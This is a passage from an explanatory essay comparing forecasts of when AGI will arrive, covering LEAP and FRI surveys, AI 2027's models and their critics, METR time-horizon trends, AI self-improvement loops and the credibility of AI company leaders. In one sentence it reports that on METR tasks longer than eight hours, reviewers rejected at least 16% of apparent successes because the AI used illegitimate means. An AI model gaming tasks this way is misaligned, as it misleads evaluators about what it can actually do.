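The critics also complained that FRI had left out the words "best match", although a panellist might choose "rapid" as the nearest of three poor options. Even the slow scenario seemed fast to them, with AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers. Someone who expected much less had no slower option to choose.

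FRI accepted the first two points and corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question itself because they wanted something they could score in 2030, and votes can be counted even though people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also argued that asking about other panellists gets a useful answer even from someone who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. One of them added that the criticism did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. On the slow scenario, they replied that "best match" also covered slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the scenario had already come true.

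The critics were right about the probabilities, and a better survey would have asked panellists for their own probability as well as the panel's verdict. Their complaint about the slow scenario has turned out to be weaker, at least for software, because AI did months of useful work on large programs in Redwood Research's 2026 trials, far more than eight-hour jobs.

The correction also removes an apparent contradiction. If the 23% were a probability, experts in 2025 would have given a 23% chance by 2030 to AI that could outdo any software engineer and cure cancers, while experts in 2026 gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The AGI question avoids the mistake because panellists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel, so a panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit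 that AGI has arrived should give a later date.

### All tasks and all occupations

Surveys of AI researchers show even larger wording effects. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had recently published AI research. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for when all human occupations would be fully automatable. The two answers are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

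80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep even if machines were better at all the work involved. That would justify some delay, but it is hard to see how it could justify seven decades, especially as the question was whether the jobs could be automated. 80,000 Hours also suggests that respondents weren't thinking carefully, which is probably at least part of the explanation.

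The researchers also gave a 25% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. An AI that outperforms humans at every task can also do an AI researcher's tasks, so the chance for the researcher's job should be at least as high as the chance for every task. The same survey can therefore be quoted to give some support to a forecast like AI 2027's, of automated AI research within a few years, or to make it look very unlikely.

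LEAP's definition is between the survey's two. It refers to every mainly non-physical occupation but counts the tasks within each one, and it leaves out manual work. The word "occupation" may still have led some panellists to picture whole professions disappearing, and so to give later dates. FRI could test this by giving half the panel a version that mentions only tasks.

Forecasts also depend on whether a question asks for a probability or a date. The AI Futures Project notes that the 2023 survey got very different results when it asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year than when it asked for the year the chance would reach a given level. The XPT shows a similar pattern. Its superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100 that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it passes 50% around 2077. When the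 tournament asked for a date for "advanced AI", their median was 2060, 17 years earlier. For the experts, the same calculation gives 2056, compared with their stated 2046. The two questions also used different definitions, so the format can't explain the whole difference.

FRI has found a much larger effect for very small probabilities. In one of its surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The effect on a date for AGI should be much smaller, because most forecasters think AGI is fairly likely this century. But a survey median based on a single wording could still easily be off by ten years or more.

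### What definitions leave unexplained

The best way to test whether definitions explain the gap is to compare forecasters who used the same one. FutureSearch forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder at the same time as Lifland and Jurkovic, using AI 2027's definition. Its median was 2033, while Lifland's was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. This difference of three to five years comes from different expectations, mainly about work without feedback, unforeseen difficulties and large codebases.

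FutureSearch's forecast may even have been more cautious than it appeared. Schwarz broadly agreed with a reader who described the company's date as roughly the same as the prediction markets', though he noted that an SC isn't AGI. At the time, the platforms' median for AGI was 2031, and FutureSearch's date for an SC was 2033. An SC should arrive no later than an AI that can do nearly everything, so FutureSearch was more cautious than the platforms unless the platforms' tests for AGI are easier to pass than an SC's job is to do. They may be, since none of the tests for Metaculus's general AI involves a long project.

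A second pair of nearly matching questions dates from 2022. The XPT's "advanced AI" and Metaculus's general AI share three of their four requirements. The fourth is playing an Atari game in the XPT and assembling the model car on Metaculus. On 31 October 2022, the tournament's last day for updates, the Metaculus crowd's median was 2040 and the superforecasters' was 2060, according to Hadshar's figures. The difference in definitions can explain very little of that 20-year gap. If anything, the crowd's question was harder, because robots were, and still are, further behind than game-playing programs.

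There is no such match for LEAP, so any estimate is rough. Lifland's April 2025 median for TED-AI was 2031, 19 years before the LEAP experts' date of 2050. Waiting for a commercial release might account for one of those years. The cost limit might add two more, since even a system a hundred times too expensive would meet it in two years if prices fell tenfold a year, as Schwarz expected. Allowing another two years for the last few occupations and for the panel to agree makes five in total. That figure is generous because it ignores the ways LEAP's standard is easier than Lifland's. It would explain about a quarter of the gap, or a fifth if LEAP's date is converted to an overall median of 2057.

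The difference is starker in probabilities. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he saw a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. A few months later, the forecasts of LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 60%. Lifland was less sure than Kokotajlo and gave a 10% chance that even the AC wouldn't arrive until after 2085, but his median for it was still 2032. Moving the experts' dates five years earlier to allow for the stricter parts of LEAP's definition would lower their 60% only to about 53%.

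## Base rates against trend extrapolation and models of automated AI research

Once the definitions match, most of the remaining gap comes from forecasters' methods. Some look at how rarely comparable events have happened. Others extend a measured trend, and AI 2027 also adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. One person using all these methods could easily get dates 70 years apart.

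### Counting the years without AGI

AGI has never been built, so it has no observed base rate. Laplace's rule of succession can still give a starting probability. If something has not happened in n years, the rule puts the chance of it happening within the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). Researchers have been trying to build AGI for about 70 years, so the chance of AGI within the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. The chance reaches 50% over the next 71 years, in 2097.

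This rule is only an illustration, and none of the forecasting panels used it. LEAP's experts, whose overall median is around 2057, expect AGI much sooner than the rule implies. But some XPT participants considered a more elaborate method of the same kind, called semi-informative priors. Hadshar quotes one team's notes, which list the method's results as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The notes also list a result of about 50% by 2055, using a method that starts from the computing power of the human brain.

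The trouble with Laplace's rule is deciding what to count:

| What counts as a failed attempt | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Each year since 1956, when AI research began | 12% |
| Each year since 2012, when deep learning took off | 40% |
| Each unit of research effort, if the next ten years bring as much as all the years before | 50% |

All three choices are defensible, though the last seems the most natural for a field that has grown so quickly. The rule also counts 1976 and 2026 as identical failures, although AI could do very little in 1976 and by 2026 could do many programming tasks that take people hours. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of trying, so it isn't neutral even at the start.

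### The comparisons slower forecasters make

XPT participants mostly reasoned from particular precedents instead of a formula. Several teams pointed to about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI, and two named the futurist Ray Kurzweil, many of whose predictions for 2019 had failed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by the AI 2027 team, cites Kurzweil as a success. Around 2000 he predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which the paper considers to have held up well compared with what most people expected then. Both sides can cite him because his record is mixed and his date for AGI hasn't passed yet.

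Another team compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. The comparison is a good reason to expect slow progress wherever mistakes are dangerous. It applies less well to AI research, because a failed experiment wastes some computing time and the AI can try again.

One team also thought AI could run short of inputs. It argued that most human behaviour isn't in digital form, so most problems have no training data. It also noted that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' total budgets. Spending couldn't keep growing that fast, yet AI kept improving quickly. A forecaster who predicts a late date because one input is running short therefore also has to explain why better algorithms or other kinds of training couldn't make up for it.

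LEAP's experts seem to expect people to adopt AI gradually. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That would be fast for most technologies but slow for AI 2027's scenario. Slow adoption is a strong argument against rapid economic change, but it is little evidence of when AI will take over AI research, since that requires only that one AI company adopt its own product.

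### Extending the time-horizon trend

In spring 2026 the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was about 3.1 hours. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, nearly 52 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.7 times to reach that length. At the four and a half months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, this takes about 26 months, until the summer of 2028. At seven months, the average METR found for 2019 to 2025, it takes about 40 months, until the late summer of 2029.

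The recent pace is close to the faster figure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the extrapolation gives 24 months, or 19 to 30 months across the confidence interval.

A superhuman coder (SC) would need a longer horizon than one month. Lifland's median estimate of that horizon in April 2025 was ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, which is 12.7 doublings from 3.1 hours. At the same two doubling times, an SC would arrive in early 2031 or autumn 2033. Raising the threshold from one month to ten years delays the date by two and a half to four years, whereas using the slower doubling time delays the one-month date by just over one year. Nobody can yet measure the horizon an SC needs, although METR can measure the doubling time.

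Errors in estimating today's time horizon matter less. METR (2026) reported that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. An error that large is only 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months.

A bigger problem is that METR is running out of suitable tasks. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it couldn't confirm that an AI had a 160-hour horizon. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first counted as successes, because the AI had used illegitimate means.

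The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on METR's old estimate. Its author expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of companies' computing power and they could no longer scale it up so fast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had given the same reason for expecting a slowdown. METR's October figure shows no sign of a slowdown, but it leaves out the newest models.

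AI 2027 uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the slower trend, which began in 2019, should continue into the early 2030s. The faster trend began only in 2024, so it might last until the summer of 2028. That would be just long enough to reach a one-month horizon, but far too short to reach a ten-year horizon.

### titotal's criticism of the faster-than-exponential curve

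In AI 2027's time-horizon model, Jurkovic gave a 40% chance, and Lifland 45%, that successive doublings would get shorter, before counting any help from AI with research. In those cases each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the first took 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6.

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that these shrinking doubling times add up to no more than 45 months (4.5/0.1), however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever horizon it starts from. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for a superhuman coder (SC).

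titotal also drew six curves through METR's data, each with an excuse for ignoring the points it missed, and compared when they would reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's required horizons:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
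| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. With a measured horizon of only about three hours in spring 2026, the two fastest are clearly wrong, but the other four are still possible.

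The AI Futures Project answered at length that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It liked the six curves, said the section would have suited its own blog, and accepted that its argument for shrinking doubling times had been underdeveloped. But it now thought it should have given the idea more than 45% weight.

Their main argument is that growth in time horizons must become faster than exponential at some point if an AI that beats people at tasks of every length is possible. A task's length is the time it takes people, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since it would mean finishing tasks that take a person forever. The dispute is partly over whether horizons measure performance relative to people or the difficulty of the task itself.

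The authors replied to the nanosecond test that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. Someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should therefore also assume a longer first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure, which largely determines the date.

Lifland later tried to estimate the figure without checking how it would affect the model. He compared the difficulty of going from one hour to four hours with that of going from one week to four weeks, and his answers implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the one before. For the range from weeks to years, they implied about 30%. His answers therefore support strong acceleration, but mostly at horizons that AI hasn't reached. With 7% instead of 10%, the original formula gives an infinite horizon after 64 months, in mid-2030.

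The authors fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, plus a few they found themselves. These corrections moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. titotal was right that the model was fragile, but AI 2027's date was still well within the range of plausible outcomes after the corrections.

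### How AI research could speed itself up

The AI R&D progress multiplier counts only progress on algorithms and assumes that computing power stays fixed, because better software can't build chip factories by itself.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster but progress on algorithms only five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it 100 times faster less than doubles the project's speed, because the other half takes as long as before. They reached their estimate of five by also counting other gains, such as more flexibility in which projects get priority.

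The multiplier has a large effect on what happens after the SC. Suppose the step from SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes people four years, and the multiplier rises by a constant percentage for each month of human work. If it goes from 5 to 25, the step takes a little under five months. If it goes from 2 to 10, it takes about a year. (Four FutureSearch forecasters gave a median of about six and a half months.)

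The forecast date for the superhuman coder (SC) can depend on how the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises beforehand. Lifland and Jurkovic intended the multiplier to rise from about 1.1 to 8.5 (in Lifland's version) by the time the SC arrived. They meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code mistakenly made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06. Because algorithms accounted for half of AI progress, the mistake raised the overall pace at that point from about 1.4 to 2 times normal, and it made their median about nine months too early.

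titotal exposed the problem by running the formula backwards. It implied that AI progress was already 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. titotal also found that without any help from AI, Lifland's median in the benchmarks-and-gaps model would have been four years later.

AI 2027's forecasting model, rebuilt in December 2025, gives early automation a much smaller role. The old version assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. The new one assumes that each improvement is harder to find than the last. This change, together with lower estimates of how much AI helps before the superhuman coder (SC) arrives, delayed the SC's forecast arrival by about two years. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about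 another year. These revisions corrected the forecasters' reasoning and were not responses to disappointing AI progress. They moved the forecast in the direction argued for by those who expected slower progress.

### The METR and FRI pilot survey

In August 2025 METR and FRI published a survey about this feedback loop. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. To meet that threshold, "effective compute" had to grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

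Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold. AI 2027 attributes half of progress to algorithms, so a superhuman coder (SC) with a multiplier of 5 on algorithmic progress would make overall progress three times as fast.

FRI then asked for the same probability on the assumption that AI had achieved various results by 2027:

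| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

A high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, because many participants already expected one by 2027. The groups differed more over a third possible result, a panel of experts agreeing that AI can replace human researchers. Given that result, the expert group thought a threefold speedup more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

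METR concluded that seeing whether AI could do month-long research would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Given such an AI, the medians converge on about a 20% chance of a large acceleration, whereas AI 2027 treats it as almost certain. Even the experts in this survey were therefore far more sceptical of the feedback loop than AI 2027 is. The deadline explains some of this difference, because an AI that arrived in late 2027 would have little more than a year to produce the required progress.

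The survey also covered four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates substantially when they assumed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical and technical limits, or human intervention, to prevent such events.

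There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed any of these medians. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### LEAP's forecasts on AI research and development

FRI returned to the subject with a much larger group in LEAP's Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of things that would affect a feedback loop or follow from one, such as coding ability and computing power:

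| Question | Starting point | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems | Not given | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million in late 2025 | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
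| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | About 7% through 2040 |
| Three companies with at most five employees, each worth $10 billion | Not given | 50% chance by the end of 2032 |

Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the coding problems, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three of them. The result may therefore exaggerate how much AI improved, but the forecast was still several years too slow. The superforecasters disagreed widely, and a quarter expected at least 60% by 2030.

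The data-centre forecast gives more support to the slower view. Growth from 36 to 92 gigawatts in six years is only about 17% a year. AI's computing power should grow faster than that, since chips improve and AI can take a larger share of each data centre, but power and construction would still limit how many experiments a company could run.

The forecast for tiny companies is surprisingly bold. If three firms with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion by 2032, AI is probably doing most of their work, unless investors have overvalued them. Yet in spring 2026 the median expert didn't expect AGI until 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. Panellists with similar forecasts sometimes gave opposite reasons for them. Some thought the high valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

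### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up its own development without causing runaway acceleration. If each round of improvement is smaller than the last, the acceleration fades unless people keep adding computing power and researchers.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this is the likely outcome. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and that they may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

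In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain produces another that is a fixed fraction of its size, and the loop sustains itself if that fraction is at least 1. If the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, the fraction is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later rounds together add only 11% to 25% to the original gain. That would hardly change a date several years away.

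*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical objection to curves that reach infinity in a finite time. Growth can do that only if the time needed for each cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new model needs at least a month of training, for example, a company can complete at most twelve cycles a year, however capable the model is. The objection rules out titotal's infinite curve as a literal forecast, but not a very fast takeoff, because growth could still be faster than exponential.

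AI 2027's authors have come closer to Naam's view than their scenario suggests. Their 2025 takeoff model had each doubling of the multiplier taking about 70% as long as the one before. With a first doubling of one year, five doublings would take 2.8 years. Their December model looks at what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, if the only further improvement is in how well it chooses and interprets experiments. In the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so the same five would take 7.4 years. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% were at least as explosive as the 2025 model. (The full model moves faster than this because it also includes growing computing power and better coding.)

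Naam's estimate applies to a loop in which people still do much of the work. It could rise sharply once AI can do the steps that delay the rest, such as choosing good experiments. AI 2027's first milestones also don't require a self-sustaining loop. Doubling the pace of progress would bring an SC years closer, even if progress slowed again afterwards. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he may be doing the same, and that the question needs better data. He published his essay in September 2026, before METR's November finding on how much faster Anthropic was making AI progress.

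## How much weight forecasters give to AI company insiders and to one another

Much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is inside a few companies, so outside forecasters have to decide how far to believe the people who work there. *AI 2027* gives their views more weight than most forecasters do. It begins by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and its PDF edition adds that dismissing this as hype would be a "grave mistake". Most of the experts on FRI's panel, LEAP, have given such predictions little weight.

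### Company leaders' dates and LEAP's

The Forecasting Research Institute listed recent predictions by company leaders for comparison when it published LEAP's first results. The AGI date in the last column comes from the panel's later survey, in April and May 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Closest forecast by LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | AGI in 2050, if it comes this century |
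| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | AGI in 2050, if it comes this century |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | AGI in 2050, if it comes this century |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027 | 60% chance that AI at least helps substantially to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 |
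| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | White-collar employment grows by 2% by 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | Something like AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | AGI in 2050, if it comes this century |

The experts expected office hiring to grow more slowly than the 6.8% implied by the past trend, but they did not forecast anything close to mass unemployment. The Nobel Prize claim is harder to compare, and FRI found its implications unclear. It is also where the panel now looks worst, because according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although he thinks formal validation could take several years.

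The AGI forecasts imply a rough upper limit on how much the typical panellist trusts AI company leaders, who mostly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Someone who gave those dates a one-in-five chance of being right would have to put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 20% or more, but the median expert's answers don't imply a 20% chance until 2039. Even allowing an extra year or two for LEAP's requirement that the AI be on sale at a reasonable price, the typical expert must think the leaders are very probably wrong.

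LEAP's industry members mostly agreed with its other experts, but this is weak evidence about what insiders believe because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at leading AI companies. With about 70 people in each group, a standard statistical test would detect a gap of half a standard deviation about five times in six. A test comparing those 20 people with the 68 economists would detect such a gap only about half the time. FRI's summary of the 2026 survey gives no separate AGI date for industry members.

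Industry was also the hardest group to recruit. According to Murphy and colleagues, 57 of the 1,640 industry candidates on FRI's full list (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with about 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists and 11% of the policy researchers. These are not exactly response rates, because FRI sampled some of its larger lists at random. FRI's main conclusions held when it reweighted its results to correct for who took part. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics that FRI can observe, and it probably can't observe whether someone has seen an unreleased model.

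In 2025, superforecasters discounted the leaders' claims even more than the experts did. They were more optimistic than the experts only about drug discovery. They expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

### Reasons to trust insiders and to doubt them

Insiders see new models, experimental results and research plans before anyone else. 80,000 Hours considers company leaders among the people who have been most right about recent progress. It estimated that, as of January 2025, they saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. It thought this was too optimistic, but perhaps by only a few years.

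Early access to models gives insiders little advantage in long-range forecasting. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that companies' internal models were only about a month ahead of their public ones, and seeing a model a month early can't justify a date twenty years earlier than someone else's. If insiders have a large advantage, it has to come from knowing how well new training methods are working or how much AI is speeding up research. The advantage would also grow if companies began to hold models back, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

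Kokotajlo used to be an insider, and AI 2027 lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources. But the reasoning behind his 2027 date, as Lifland described it on AXRP, didn't depend on confidential information. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train it to do those. Both models behind the forecast also start from METR's published data. Most of AI 2027's argument therefore doesn't depend on how much weight a reader gives to chief executives.

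The most common objection to trusting company leaders is that they make money from optimism. One reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that they are under enormous pressure to state short timelines because they compete for investment, and that nobody relies on cryptocurrency executives to forecast cryptocurrency's future. The leaders' dates partly fit this objection. Hassabis, whose company is funded by Google, gave later dates than Altman or Amodei, who have to raise money from investors. He also moved his date later during 2025, from three to five years away in January to five to ten in August. But a warning of 20% unemployment seems unlikely to help sell a product, and could easily bring regulation. A financial motive is a good reason to ignore how confident a leader sounds, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

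Selection is a more serious problem because it affects honest people too. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to found or join an AI company, so staff would forecast early dates even if they learned nothing there. In 2021, for example, Kokotajlo published his forecast of the years to 2026, and OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. His interest in rapid AI progress can't have come from working there. He was also less free to speculate in public while at OpenAI. Outsiders therefore hear much more from chief executives than from the researchers who might disagree with them.

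Many of the leaders' claims are also too vague to check. Altman made his prediction without defining AGI, and Hassabis spoke of something we could "sort of reasonably call AGI". Such wording lets a leader announce success early or delay the announcement for years.

### How accurate company leaders have been

In his October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of falling for the leaders' hype. But he also criticized his own forecasts as too slow.

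A rule like this depends heavily on which claims one counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks the loudest public predictions about AI, gives a much worse picture. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders:

- Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
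- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Amodei's that AI would soon be writing 90% of code

Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, and five is a tiny sample.

The two verdicts also conflict less than they seem to, because an event that arrives a year late is a miss on the website but still fits Todd's rule. The wording of a prediction matters too, as Amodei's claim about code shows. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In October, as Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* recounts, he said the 90% figure was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. This claim is much narrower than the original, which was about code in general, but it matters more for AI 2027 because the scenario depends on what AI does inside the leading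 company.

Musk's forecasts are harder to defend. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, the second date looks wrong too.

Todd's rule is also difficult to extend to AGI. If things predicted for six months ahead take up to 18, leaders might be up to a year late whatever they predict, or they might need up to three times as long as they say. For short forecasts there is no difference, but for AGI there is a very large one:

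| Leader | Latest date in the prediction | If up to a year late | If up to three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Amodei | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Early 2034 |
| Altman | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2037 |
| Hassabis | 2030 to 2035 | 2031 to 2036 | 2040 to 2055 |

A constant delay would put most of these dates close to AI 2027's. A proportional delay would put them anywhere from 2027 to the middle of the century, although only the later end of Hassabis's range would reach the LEAP experts' median of 2050. The leaders' recent record therefore supports taking their forecasts for the next year or two seriously, but it is much less useful for judging their forecasts for the 2030s. Even so, the typical LEAP expert seems to discount the leaders' forecasts too heavily.

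### When forecasts share the same sources

Forecasters also defer to one another. An average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the standard argument for this assumes people's judgements are independent and unbiased.

Suppose ten people forecast the year of AGI, five using one model and five using another. Each model's date has a typical error (standard deviation) of six years, and each person's own adjustments add a typical error of three years. If all ten had used separate models, the error of their average would be about 2.1 years. With only two models, it is about 4.3 years, roughly what two or three independent forecasters would achieve. Adding a hundred more people who used the same two models would hardly reduce this error, because they would repeat the models' errors.

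The groups in this debate have many connections:

| Groups | Known connection |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project and Samotsvety | Lifland belongs to both and took part in Samotsvety's discussions of AGI |
| AI Futures Project and FutureSearch | FutureSearch is a co-author of AI 2027's timelines supplement and adapted its model |
| FutureSearch and Metaculus | Schwarz was Metaculus's chief technology officer before he ran FutureSearch |
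| AI Futures Project and Metaculus | The project cites Metaculus dates alongside its own |
| FRI's 2022 tournament and LEAP | FRI drew the superforecasters from much the same pool |

Schwarz's former job is a weak connection, and nothing suggests that it affects what Metaculus users forecast. FutureSearch's use of AI 2027's model matters far more. Because of it, when FutureSearch and Lifland both expect a superhuman coder (SC) in the early 2030s, their agreement is little more than one piece of evidence. The shared model also makes their disagreements more useful to compare, because it can't be the cause of them.

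Other influences are harder to trace. AI 2027 received comments from more than 100 people before publication, and some of them may well have made forecasts elsewhere. Many forecasters also rely on METR's time horizons, so a flaw in METR's tasks could shift several groups' dates in the same direction.

LEAP is more independent of AI 2027 than FutureSearch or Samotsvety is, but its members aren't fully independent of each other. FRI let invitees recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations, and people tend to recommend colleagues they respect. Members can also compare their forecasts with the rest of the panel's once FRI publishes the results, and they had had several chances to do so by the 2026 survey.

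A forecaster who knows little about AI will probably become more accurate by moving her estimate towards the Metaculus median. But if she then enters the adjusted date on Metaculus, she makes the crowd look larger without adding any information. It would help if forecasters published two dates, one from their own reasoning and one after accounting for other people's views. AI 2027's supplement comes close to this by separating the model's dates from the all-things-considered ones, though the second set adjusts for more than other people's views.

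### Claims that only insiders can check

A company's report about its own productivity is the hardest evidence for outsiders to weigh. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average fourfold gain from AI, while Kokotajlo later estimated that AI was making coding at the leading companies about twice as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the Mythos model had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, in a piece included in the reading for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to believe the fourfold figure. Staff could be honest and still wrong, because people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help.

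An outsider should give such a report less weight the more likely the company would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% chance that the fourfold gain is real. She thinks the company would report it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The report raises her estimate only to 27%. If an outside evaluator would confirm a real gain 90% of the time and a false one only 10% of the time, confirmation would raise her estimate from 20% to 69%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a careful check by someone with access can be more informative than many statements by executives.

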